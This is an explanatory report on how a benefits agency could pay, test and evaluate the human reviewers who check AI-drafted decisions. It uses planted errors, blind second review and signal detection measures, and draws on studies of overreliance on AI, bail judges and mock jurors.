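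The argument is theoretical, and the evidence for its main assumption comes from jobs such as writing and customer support, not reviewing. But it is easy to imagine managers at the benefits agency keeping the job title of reviewer, cutting the time to 30 seconds a draft, and hiring people willing to click "approve" for less pay.

### Paying only for confirmed catches

Paying reviewers for accuracy is expensive because most of the money goes to cases where the AI was right and the reviewer made no difference. Paying them for each verified AI error they catch avoids paying for those cases.

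The bonus still has to be £87 to make up for £1.83 of extra time, because careful checking changes the result in only 2.1% of cases. But the agency now pays it only when the AI was wrong and the reviewer caught it, which happens in 2.4% of cases (3% × 80%), so the average cost is £2.10 a case. At a 0.5% error rate the bonus rises to £524, but the agency pays it in only 0.4% of cases, and the average cost is again £2.10. The average cost doesn't depend on the error rate, because rarer errors raise the bonus and reduce the number of bonuses in the same proportion.

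The table compares the two kinds of pay, again ignoring wrong reversals. It includes the 2,000 doubtful drafts from the agency's earlier plan, 12% of which are wrong. The last column shows how much catch bonuses would typically vary from month to month (one standard deviation) for a careful reviewer who checked 1,400 drafts and averaged about £2,930 in bonuses.

| Error rate | Reward or bonus needed | Accuracy pay, cost per case | Catch pay, cost per case | Monthly variation in catch pay |
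|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% (doubtful drafts) | £22 | £21.30 | £2.10 | £240 |
| 3% | £87 | £87 | £2.10 | £500 |
| 0.5% | £524 | £523 | £2.10 | £1,240 |

Catch pay has several hidden drawbacks, despite looking like good value. The most serious is that it rewards indiscriminate overrides. A reviewer who reversed every draft without reading any would catch every error. At a 3% error rate, they would earn £2.62 a case, more than a careful reviewer earns even before accounting for the effort of checking.

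To prevent this, the agency has to charge reviewers for wrong reversals. Deducting £3 for each one would make reversing everything a losing strategy, and would cost a careful reviewer only about 3p a case. But with a bonus of almost £90 and a charge of £3, a reviewer would still gain by overriding a draft that had just a one in 30 chance of being wrong. The charge should reflect how bad the agency thinks a wrong reversal is. For refusals, where a wrongly refused claim is five times as bad as a wrongly paid one, the charge should be a fifth of the bonus. The bonus for catching an error would then be about £96 and the charge for a wrong reversal about £19, and a reviewer would gain by overriding only if the chance of an error was above one in six.

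Catch pay without a proper charge can also keep reviewers doing work that does harm. At a 0.5% error rate, a £524 bonus would still lead reviewers to check every draft carefully, while accuracy pay at least gives them no reason to. The agency should therefore work out whether a group of cases needs review before deciding how to pay for it.

Reviewers bear more risk too. At a 0.5% error rate, a careful reviewer would catch five or six errors in an average month. In about one month in five, they would catch three or fewer through bad luck and earn less than £1,600 in bonuses. Reviewers would want extra pay for accepting this risk. Checking the doubtful drafts gives a much steadier income because errors turn up every day. The Wharton article recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look. The agency's plan for doubtful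 drafts does something similar with an ordinary system, as long as the system's confidence scores are reliable.

Somebody also has to confirm that the errors reviewers report are real. With 3% of drafts wrong, careful reviewers override 337 a month. If a senior reviewer on £30 an hour spends half an hour on each, confirmation costs about £5,000 a month, or 50p for every draft reviewed. This is far less work than accuracy pay would need, because nobody has to verify the 9,663 drafts that reviewers approved. But the scheme depends on the senior reviewer being right. If they tend to side with the AI, reviewers will soon learn not to report the kinds of errors that get rejected.

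Finally, reviewers would profit from the AI's mistakes. A reviewer who noticed that the system always misread one type of payslip could tell the developers, who would fix it, or keep quiet and collect £87 each time. The agency would need to reward the report generously or accept that it might never hear about the fault. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proposes paying the bonus for planted errors instead, so reviewers could still earn it after the developers had fixed the real ones.

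### Bonuses that made little difference

The formulas assume that people respond to money and that they do better when they try harder. Experiments with people who check AI answers only partly support each assumption.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested a large bonus for online raters who judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI, were factually accurate. Some raters worked alone, and others had help from an AI fact-checker. Those in the bonus groups could double their hourly pay by rating at least six sentences and getting 80% right. The main results cover 280 difficult sentences, on which the fact-checker was right only about 60% of the time.

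The bonus raised the accuracy of raters working alone from 67.3% to 68.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. It may have helped with the hardest sentences, because raters working alone improved from 61.4% to 67.1% on those the fact-checker had got wrong, a barely statistically significant gain. But raters who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict were no more accurate overall with a bonus than without one. The fact-checker still misled them when it was wrong, so doubling their pay did not eliminate their overreliance. Jain and colleagues note that an earlier experiment by Vasconcelos and others (2023) found that higher stakes did reduce overreliance.

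The design of the bonus may be partly to blame. A rater who is right 70% of the time has a 42% chance of scoring at least 80% on six sentences, but only an 11% chance on 36, which is roughly how many the average participant rated. People who rated many sentences would have needed to improve a lot to have a good chance of winning the bonus. Jain and colleagues also ran the bonus groups with AI help a week after their comparison groups, so something besides the bonus might also have changed.

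Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, also found no benefit from a bonus. Their 192 participants each answered four hard questions about law, medicine or an invented language, after discussing them with an older OpenAI model that they knew was usually right. Half knew they could win £6 for questioning the model well, but this had no significant effect on their accuracy or on how far they deferred to the model. After the discussion, participants were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone.

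This is weak evidence against bonuses in general, because the £6 didn't depend on getting the questions right. A participant won it only if their conversation helped another copy of the AI improve by at least ten percentage points on 72 similar questions, which nobody managed. Participants could hardly have known what kind of effort would win, and they were already getting about £18 for taking part.

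The £3 bonus for data annotators in the wheelchair experiment made a clear difference only to those who had the full rules. Holstein and colleagues cite a 2015 study of online workers that similarly found that performance pay improved quality only on tasks where extra effort helps. This suggests the agency should write good instructions before it offers bonuses. It should also check whether reviewers who take longer catch more errors, because if they don't, a bonus will mostly pay for slower work.

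Pay also matters when interpreting research on overreliance. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 experiments in which online workers made decisions with AI help. In 47, the researchers offered a bonus on top of a basic payment. In about 40 others, participants got only a basic payment, so they earned the same whether or not they checked the AI's answer. Most papers didn't explain how the researchers chose the amount.

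Some of the overreliance in these experiments may therefore be an ordinary response to a flat fee, and might disappear if wrong answers reduced participants' pay. Jain and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that it would. It is also unclear how well results from any of these bonus experiments predict what professionals would do. A nurse or benefits officer may care about patients or claimants, want a promotion, or fear a complaint, and a few pounds from a researcher can't reproduce those motives.

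### Work the bonus doesn't measure

Besides catching errors, reviewers at the benefits agency phone claimants, record which documents they relied on and escalate unusual cases. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs like this, in which an employer can measure some tasks but not others. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a strong reward for the measurable ones draws effort away from the rest. Sometimes the employer does better to pay a fixed wage with no bonus.

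An £87 catch bonus could easily have this effect. A reviewer who suspects a refusal is wrong should sometimes phone the claimant, but the call takes time and earns no bonus if it shows that the AI was right. Under the agency's new instructions, reviewers should also escalate refusals that follow the rules but seem clearly unjust. If only overrides earn a bonus, reviewers will be tempted to override these cases themselves or leave them alone. The agency could pay the same bonus to a reviewer who escalates a refusal that a senior reviewer then overturns. That would fix one distortion, but the agency can't set a bonus for every useful thing a reviewer does.

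The agency can use a smaller bonus, which would distort less, if it pays reviewers separately for their time. The £87 has to be so large because reviewers paid by the case lose £1.83 whenever they check properly. If they earn £20 an hour and have six minutes for each draft, a careful check requires only the effort of concentrating. Perhaps they would give up 20p a case to avoid that effort, though this is a guess. A bonus of about £9.50 per catch would then be enough at a 3% error rate. On the doubtful drafts, where errors are more common, about £2.40 would be enough.

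A reviewer who checked 1,400 doubtful drafts in a month would earn £2,800 in wages and about £320 in bonuses. Careful checking would cost the agency about £2.23 a draft in total, not much more than the £2.10 that catch pay costs on its own. An unlucky month would cost the reviewer a small part of their income instead of most of it, and they would gain less by skipping a phone call or hiding a fault in the system.

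This works only if reviewers are free to use the six minutes. If managers still rank them by how many cases they close, each careful check could lower a reviewer's standing or lose them a promotion, and £2.40 won't make up for that. The agency would have to raise the bonus again or, more cheaply, stop ranking people by speed.

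## Testing reviewers with planted errors and blind second reviews

Pay and clear instructions give reviewers a reason to look for errors, but people who are looking still miss things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts a 2005 experiment in which the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner gave people a mock baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

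Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity usually reduces both false alarms and correct detections. This suggests that people who seldom find anything want stronger evidence before they report something and give up searching sooner. Reviewers at the benefits agency are in a similar position, since 97 of every 100 drafts they open are correct.

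Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a city hospital over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases as a single set, half of which had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in normal work than in the single set. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, the research team estimates that rarity may explain about half of the cancers that breast screening misses.

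A particular kind of error can be rare even when errors are common. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports on players of the game Airport Scanner, who looked for 78 illegal items. Thirty of these each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted them 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to recognise. Still, a benefits reviewer who catches misread payslips every week could well overlook a mistake that the AI makes twice a year.

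Trying harder helps less than one would expect. Researchers have made people wait before answering, shown them half the picture at a time, and used eye trackers to point out the parts they hadn't looked at, but none of these removed the effect. Rewards do somewhat better. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), people found rare targets faster and more accurately when different targets earned different rewards, though a target's frequency still mattered more than its reward.

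The effect has limits. In easy searches, people miss some targets because they press a button too quickly, and they correct these mistakes if they get the chance. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013) found no extra misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. All of these experiments used pictures, whereas a benefits reviewer compares a draft with documents and may be less affected if the instructions list which facts to check.

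### False bombs in the baggage

Airports have tested their baggage screeners with planted threats for years. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a system that adds pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags. Many countries require this system. A screener who spots a false threat learns at once that it was a test. American screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard have to retrain.

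*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it. Screeners in that research also said the system made their job more engaging. The airports may have differed in other ways, and governments keep the performance data secret. Riz à Porta and colleagues add that some projected images look unrealistic, which could make them less useful.

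Becker and colleagues tested the idea on students, who looked for a T among L shapes. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T, and pointed out the T after each answer, the students found more Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed below about 2%.

But in a second experiment, where students looked for either a T or an O, planting only Ts made them no better at finding Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that this was because students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen planted most often, and didn't inspect more shapes overall. An agency that plants only misread payslips should therefore expect its reviewers to get better at finding those errors and perhaps no others.

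A fourth experiment tested whether the students needed to be shown the planted targets afterwards. They found more of the frequently planted letter with or without this feedback, but more of the rarely planted letter only with it.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, got a more worrying result. They compared an Australian practice, in which two radiologists read every mammogram and a third settles disagreements, with having one person read each real image and using the time saved to add images with planted targets. In their more realistic experiment, which used fuzzy discs in place of tumours, people probably found more targets with planting, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. People had become more willing to report a tumour without getting better at recognising one. Only about 14 people did the initial reading, but Chen and Howe considered the result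 bad enough to advise against a clinical trial.

Studies of professionals have been more encouraging. Chen and Howe cite experiments with laboratory staff who screen for cervical cancer and with newly trained airport screeners. In both, short bursts of frequent targets made people better at telling targets from harmless images and quicker to report targets.

Some errors in the agency's drafts are obvious once a reviewer looks at them, like the T, while others are hard to judge even then, like the fuzzy disc. A wrong date of birth is obvious, so planting more errors of that kind should do little harm. Whether a claimant had a good reason for applying late is harder to judge, and planting many such cases could teach reviewers to object to everything.

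These experiments also planted far more targets than most employers would plant errors. Becker's experiment raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%, and Chen and Howe's raised it from 4% to 44%. If 2% of the agency's cases were planted errors, the share of wrong drafts would rise only from 3% to about 5%. Sending reviewers only the 2,000 doubtful drafts, 12% of which are wrong, would do more to keep them alert and would require no planted errors. At 2%, planted errors are mainly useful for paying reviewers and measuring their work.

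### A bonus that doesn't depend on the AI's accuracy

The planted-error bonus in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* avoids the rising cost of accuracy pay. Each case has a chance ρ of being a plant, and a reviewer who corrects one earns a bonus b. The employer announces both numbers. A reviewer who wants to come out ahead then chooses the effort, e, at which

ρ × μ(b) × q′(e) = c′(e)

The other symbols mean the following:

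- μ(b) is what the bonus is worth to the reviewer. For someone who dislikes risk, £200 may be worth less than twice as much as £100.
- q(e) is the chance of catching an AI error with effort e, and q′(e) is how fast that chance rises with a little more effort.
- c(e) is what the effort costs the reviewer, and c′(e) is how fast that cost rises.

The left side is what the reviewer earns on average from slightly more effort, and the right side is the added burden of that effort. As long as the left side is larger, the reviewer benefits from working harder. The AI's error rate appears on neither side, so a better AI doesn't weaken the incentive. In the simplest case, where q(e) = e, c(e) = ½e² and the reviewer values money at face value, effort equals ρ × b.

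At the benefits agency, reviewers have only two levels of effort to choose from. A careful check costs £1.83 more than a glance and raises the chance of catching an error by 70 percentage points. If 2% of cases are plants, the bonus must satisfy

2% × 70% × b ≥ £1.83

which gives about £131. Careful reviewers would collect it on 1.6% of cases, at an average cost of £2.10 a case. A bonus for catching real errors costs the same on average but has to rise as the AI improves, whereas this one stays at £131. If the agency already pays reviewers by the hour, and careful checking costs them only 20p in effort, about £14 is enough.

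The agency could instead plant errors in 4% of cases and pay £65 for each. The average bonus cost wouldn't change, but reviewers would spend twice as much time on invented cases. Their income would also be steadier, so those who dislike risk would need less money overall.

In the paper's model, reviewers never turn a correct decision into a wrong one. Real reviewers sometimes do, so this bonus needs the same safeguards as a bonus for catching real errors: a charge for wrong reversals, and a senior reviewer to confirm overrides of real drafts.

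Yin, Su and Li tested their scheme only on simulated workers. One simulation used survey data on Americans' approval of messages from Joe Biden and Donald Trump after the 2020 election, and another used data on proteins. The aim was to estimate an average or a relationship from a limited number of human labels. Combining planted errors with better selection of cases to label gave equally precise estimates for about 80% less money in the survey and 70% less for the proteins. The simulated workers followed the theory's equation, so these results show how much an employer could save if real workers did too. Nobody has yet tested whether they do.

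### If reviewers recognise the plants

The scheme fails if reviewers can identify every plant before doing any work, but Yin, Su and Li argue that partial recognition does less damage. In their model, a reviewer's incentive to check depends on how likely an ordinary case seems to be a plant. This probability, ρ_posterior, replaces ρ in the equation. As long as it stays above zero, the reviewer has some reason to check.

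If the agency's reviewers can spot some plants from their style, so that an ordinary draft seems only 1.6% likely to be a plant instead of 2%, the bonus must rise from £131 to £164. The paper simulated the same 20% drop in likelihood without raising the bonus, and its method did somewhat worse but still beat the alternatives.

The simplest way to keep reviewers from recognising a test is to reuse mistakes the AI has made. A reviewer can then identify a draft as a plant only by finding the error, which is the work the agency wants done. Mistakes invented by staff are easier to produce in large numbers, but reviewers may learn what they look like. When the answer is an amount of money, the size of the error also matters, because a careful reviewer might reasonably ignore a payment that is 10p out and would spot one that is £10,000 out at a glance.

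### Running the scheme at the agency

The agency could start with AI errors that reviewers have already corrected. These are probably easier to catch than the errors reviewers missed, so a catch rate measured on them alone would be too high. The agency should add errors found through appeals and audits, and include both wrong grants and wrong refusals. It should also vary the type of mistake, because the students in Becker's experiments improved only at catching the types that had been planted.

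Each planted error also needs a right answer that a reviewer could reach from the file. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 had given participants enough information to work out the best decision, even in principle. An agency could make the same mistake by planting an error that shows up only in a document the reviewer never receives, and then marking the reviewer down for missing it.

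A planted claim should be a copy of a closed claim with a new name and new dates, so that no real person is waiting for the result. The computer system must withdraw the planted claim as soon as the reviewer decides, before any letter or payment goes out. The agency also tells reviewers to phone the claimant when a fact is missing. An invented claimant can't answer, so reviewers would soon learn to identify planted claims by phoning. To prevent this, the agency should avoid planted claims that need a call, or have a colleague play the claimant.

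Staff should know that some errors are planted, how common these are and what bonus they earn for catching them, because a bonus can't motivate people who don't know about it. Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted targets, since a hospital could not deceive its radiologists, and the targets still changed how people responded. After each test, the system should show the reviewer the planted error, especially if they missed it. Becker and colleagues recommend this because targets that reviewers don't notice can't remind them that targets exist.

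The agency also needs to track wrong reversals from the first day. If the catch rate rises from 80% to 90% and wrong reversals triple, reviewers may be objecting more often rather than getting better at spotting errors.

### Skill and readiness to override

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the ability to tell right from wrong from the readiness to object. It measures the ability with d′ (pronounced "d-prime") and the readiness with c, the criterion:

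d′ = z(catch rate) − z(wrong reversal rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(wrong reversal rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(1%) is −2.33. A careful reviewer at the agency catches 80% of errors and wrongly reverses 1% of correct drafts. This reviewer's d′, which is higher for more skilled reviewers, is 0.84 + 2.33, or 3.17, and their c, which is higher for reviewers more reluctant to override, is 0.74.

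The table compares this reviewer with three others. The last two columns assume 10,000 drafts, 3% of them wrong. "Net benefit" is the number of errors corrected minus the number of correct decisions made wrong. The final column counts each corrected error five times, the weight the agency has chosen for wrong refusals.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Wrong reversals | d′ | c | Net benefit | Net benefit, errors count five times |
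|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 80% | 1% | 3.17 | 0.74 | 143 | 1,103 |
| Quicker to override | 90% | 3% | 3.16 | 0.30 | −21 | 1,059 |
| Slower to override | 60% | 0.2% | 3.13 | 1.31 | 161 | 881 |
| More skilled | 90% | 1% | 3.61 | 0.52 | 173 | 1,253 |

The first three reviewers are almost equally skilled. A manager who looked only at planted errors would rank the quick overrider as high as the team's most skilled member, although the quick overrider's decisions add more errors than they remove. The slow overrider would look worst, but does more good than the careful reviewer if all mistakes are equally bad.

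How ready a reviewer should be to override depends on the AI's error rate, p, and on the harm each mistake does. Under the theory's usual assumptions, the best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − p) ÷ p × (harm of a wrong reversal ÷ harm of a missed error)] ÷ d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a reviewer with a d′ of 3.17 and an AI that is wrong 3% of the time, the best c is 1.10 if both mistakes are equally bad. It falls to 0.59 if a missed error is five times as bad. The careful reviewer, at 0.74, is a little too cautious about overriding refusals and too eager elsewhere.

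If the AI's error rate falls to 0.5%, the best c rises to 1.67 when missed errors and false alarms are equally bad. A reviewer who adjusted that far would catch fewer than half the AI's errors but would still reduce the total number of errors by about 18, whereas one who stayed at 0.74 would increase it by about 60. It is therefore partly sensible for reviewers to become more reluctant to object when errors are rare. In airports and cancer clinics, however, this is dangerous because a missed bomb or tumour is much worse than a false alarm.

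The agency should weight errors the same way when it evaluates reviewers as when it sets their bonuses. Hullman and colleagues warn that results become hard to interpret when researchers reward people under one scoring rule and evaluate them under another. A reviewer whose bonus treats a wrong refusal as five times as bad as a wrong approval will rightly override more refusals, and a supervisor who looks only at the share of correct decisions will mistake this for carelessness.

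### How many planted errors a fair score needs

A catch rate based on a handful of plants is mostly luck. To estimate a catch rate h to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, an employer needs about

1.96² × h × (1 − h) ÷ m²

known errors. For a catch rate of about 80% and a margin of 10 percentage points, that is 62 errors. At ρ = 2%, a reviewer has to see 3,100 cases to meet that many, which takes about 44 working days at 70 drafts a day. Halving the margin to five points takes four times as long.

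The same 3,100 cases give a better estimate of wrong reversals, because they include nearly 3,000 correct drafts. A careful reviewer would wrongly reverse about 29 of those drafts, which is enough to estimate the rate at 1%, give or take 0.4 points. A senior reviewer can find the wrong reversals by examining only the overrides.

Monthly scores for individuals are much less reliable. A reviewer who checks 1,400 drafts a month sees about 28 planted errors. If the agency copied the airports and required everyone who caught fewer than 70% to retrain, someone whose true catch rate was 80% would fall short in about 9% of months, or roughly once a year. The agency could combine three months of results, or give a reviewer with a low score more planted errors before acting on it. A team of ten would see 62 planted errors in less than five days, so problems that affect everyone, such as a bad instruction,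 will show up long before one person's weakness does.

### A second reviewer who sees neither answer

Planted errors measure how well reviewers catch mistakes the agency already knows about. To find mistakes it doesn't know about, the agency can take a random sample of real drafts and have a second person decide each claim from the file, without seeing the AI's draft or the first reviewer's decision. Where the two decisions differ, a third person settles the case, as in Australian breast screening.

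The second reviewer should work without seeing the AI's answer. The fact-checkers studied by Agarwal and colleagues put in less effort when the AI was confident, and a second reviewer who did this would miss the same confident mistakes as the first reviewer.

Blind second review is an expensive way to measure a catch rate. If 3% of drafts are wrong, the agency would have to review about 2,070 random drafts again to find 62 real errors. At 20 minutes to decide each claim from scratch, that would take about 690 hours and cost £13,800. A senior reviewer might need half an hour to prepare each planted error, so 62 of them would cost £930. The gap widens as the AI improves. At an error rate of 0.5%, the second review would need 12,400 drafts.

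The second reviewer also makes mistakes. Someone who decides 95% of claims correctly would get about 100 of the 2,070 wrong, more than the number of real errors in the sample. Without the third person, the agency would blame the AI and its reviewers for mistakes they hadn't made.

Two reviewers also tend to miss the same errors. Suppose 60 of every 100 errors are easy and everyone catches them, while each reviewer catches half of the other 40. The first reviewer's true catch rate is 80%. But the second reviewer finds only 80 of the errors, and the first will have caught 70 of those, so the first reviewer's rate appears to be 87.5%. Planted errors don't have this particular bias because the agency knows about all of them.

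A reasonable compromise is to measure catch rates with planted errors and use a smaller blind review to look for new kinds of mistake. Reviewing 200 random drafts a month would cost about £1,300, and the sample would include about six errors. Six is too few to score any reviewer, but the errors that the first reviewer missed would be good ones to plant later. If the sample includes drafts where the AI's confidence was high, the blind review can also serve as the agency's check on those drafts.

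### Whether to hide that the answer came from an AI

Reviewers may respond to who made a decision as well as to the decision itself. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark. They told some teachers that a colleague had set the mark and others that an AI had.

According to the website Silicon Canals, 1,339 teachers in Greece each saw a five-part exercise, with every part already labelled correct or incorrect, and a suggested mark of five out of ten. The labels made the fair mark easy to work out. In the harsh version, four parts were correct, so the fair mark was eight. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair mark was two. The researchers measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one.

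| Suggested mark | Average gap, "set by a colleague" | Average gap, "set by an AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.384 | 1.584 |
| Too lenient | 1.930 | 1.813 |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for other differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the gap by 22%. The plain averages differ by about 14%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. For the lenient mark, the difference between the labels could easily be due to chance.

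The researchers attribute this to people taking strictness as a sign of competence. Teachers rated the AI below a human colleague in both versions, but the gap in perceived ability was smaller when the AI was harsh. But they gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, and someone who has just let a mark stand has a reason to think well of whoever set it.

Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* emphasises that younger, more highly educated and more technologically confident teachers deferred most. The evidence for this is weaker. The effect was statistically significant only in those groups, but some margins of error overlap, so the groups may not really differ.

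If benefits reviewers behave like these teachers, they will defer to the AI most when it wrongly refuses a claim, which is the mistake the agency most wants to catch. The agency should therefore report separate catch rates for planted refusals and planted grants, because an average could hide a low rate for refusals.

Hiding the AI's involvement would probably help only a little. Teachers who thought a colleague had set the harsh mark still ended up 1.4 points away from the right answer, probably because seeing any suggested mark pulled them towards it. The AI label added only 0.2 or 0.3 points to the error. Concealment would also be hard to keep up at the agency, where every draft comes from the AI, and it would prevent reviewers from watching for the AI's typical mistakes.

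In a blind second review, a third person has to choose between a decision that began as an AI draft and one that a colleague reached alone. It is easier to hide the source of each decision from this person. The agency can put both decisions in the same format, show them in random order, and ask which one the eligibility rules support.

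## Deciding who is blamed when the reviewer or the AI is wrong

When a claimant wins an appeal or a second review finds a mistake, someone at the benefits agency may be held responsible. A reviewer who approved a wrong draft can say that the system, which is right 97% of the time, made the same mistake, but a reviewer who overrode a correct draft has no such excuse, because the right answer was already on the screen. If managers blame reviewers more for wrong overrides than for wrong approvals, reviewers have a reason to approve drafts they believe are wrong.

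### When accepting is the safest choice

Let q be the reviewer's own estimate of the chance that a draft is wrong. Approving it brings less expected blame than overriding it whenever

q × blame for a wrong approval < (1 − q) × blame for a wrong override

If a wrong override brings three times as much blame as a wrong approval, approving is safer for the reviewer unless they are more than 75% sure the AI's draft is wrong. For a refusal that the reviewer thinks is 60% likely to be wrong, approving carries an expected blame of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and overriding carries 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Approving the refusal therefore halves the reviewer's expected blame, even though the claimant is probably entitled to the money.

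Blame also depends on whether anyone notices the mistake. A senior reviewer at the agency confirms every override, so wrong overrides are nearly always noticed. A wrongly approved refusal is usually noticed only if the claimant appeals. If one in ten of these is noticed, approving a refusal is safer for the reviewer unless they are at least 91% sure it is wrong, even if both mistakes carry equal blame once noticed. The agency introduced the senior reviewer to discourage careless overrides, but this mismatch in detection also discourages good ones.

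### Bail decisions in Kentucky

American bail judges face a similar imbalance. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can ever prove that a person the judge jailed would have stayed out of trouble. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, argues that an algorithm's recommendation can change this imbalance by giving the judge something else to blame.

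Kentucky judges make their first bail decision in a few minutes, after a court officer describes the case by phone. Before June 2011, the officer could already tell them whether a simple points system rated the defendant low, moderate or high risk. That month, a new state law added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, the sum a defendant must post to leave jail. The law added no recommendation for high-risk defendants and didn't change the points system. A judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk".

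In Albright's data, which cover about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, for low- and moderate-risk defendants. It didn't rise in the same way for high-risk defendants. The risk level was already available to judges, so the increase suggests that the recommendation did more than tell them how risky a defendant was.

Albright also compared defendants just below the high-risk cutoff with those just above it. Being just below the cutoff raised the chance of release without money bail by 6.5 percentage points before the law and by 12.7 points after it. The 6.2-point difference is about 40% of the 16% rate just above the cutoff.

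The law also required judges to consider the risk level, so some of the increase could come from judges who had ignored it before. To allow for this, Albright looked at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the risk level changes but the recommendation doesn't. The pattern there suggests that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. Adjusting for the remaining cases leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30% to 40%. Release without money bail also rose by about 15 points, from 66%, for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, even though judges hardly needed an algorithm to tell that these people were low-risk.

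This is good evidence that recommendations affect judges apart from the information they contain, but weaker evidence that blame is the reason, because nobody measured blame. The recommendation came from the state legislature, and judges may have thought they should respect it. Judges could also learn from it how much risk the state was willing to accept. About 90% of cases qualified for release without money bail, while judges had been granting it in 32%. Even having to say "flight risk" makes an override slightly more trouble. The data also cover less than three months before the law.

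Research on elections gives the blame explanation some support. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* finds that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but soon returned to normal. Rates of missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed. But judges might also have wanted to look tough before an election, whatever the algorithm recommended.

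Accounts differ on how much the Kentucky reform achieved. The Intercept (2020) reports a 13-point rise in release without bail in the first months, but a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) finds little or no effect on how many people Kentucky jailed. Both can be true, since a defendant who could have paid bail goes home either way. The brief also found that some judges followed the recommendations much more closely than others.

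### How mock jurors judge doctors

Experiments with mock jurors measure blame more directly. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave about 2,000 American adults a story about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor had either followed the advice or given the other dose. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, with higher ratings meaning less blame.

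*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German participants, including 248 physicians. German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, so physicians' opinions matter more there than a jury's would. The table arranges both sets of results by the dose the patient received.

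| Who judged | Standard dose, as AI advised | Standard dose, against AI advice | Unusual dose, as AI advised | Unusual dose, against AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The newer paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as "60.07", an obvious misprint.)

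In the 2020 experiment, following the AI's advice improved a doctor's rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose improved it by only 0.68. Jurors gave a better rating to a doctor who gave the unusual dose on the AI's advice than to one who gave the standard dose against it. They were more inclined to punish doctors for ignoring unorthodox AI advice than for following it, although lawyers had worried that malpractice law would punish those who followed it.

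By 2023 the AI's support made a difference of only 0.42 points among the American jurors, about a third of the earlier effect. Attitudes to AI may have changed, but the researchers also recruited people through a different company and worded the question slightly differently. The effect went in the same direction in every group, though it was close to zero for German adults judging the unusual dose.

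Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes experiments in which Michael Bernstein and others presented more than 1,300 people with lawsuits against radiologists who had missed something on a scan, such as bleeding in a patient's brain.

| What jurors heard about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | Over 56% |
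| AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| AI missed it too, and jurors heard how often its all-clears are wrong | One-third |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly three-quarters |

Jurors blamed the radiologist much more for missing the bleed when the radiologist had contradicted an AI that turned out to be right, but only a little less when the AI had missed it too. They blamed the radiologist less when they were told the AI's error rate. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI "gets everything perfect" unless someone tells them otherwise.

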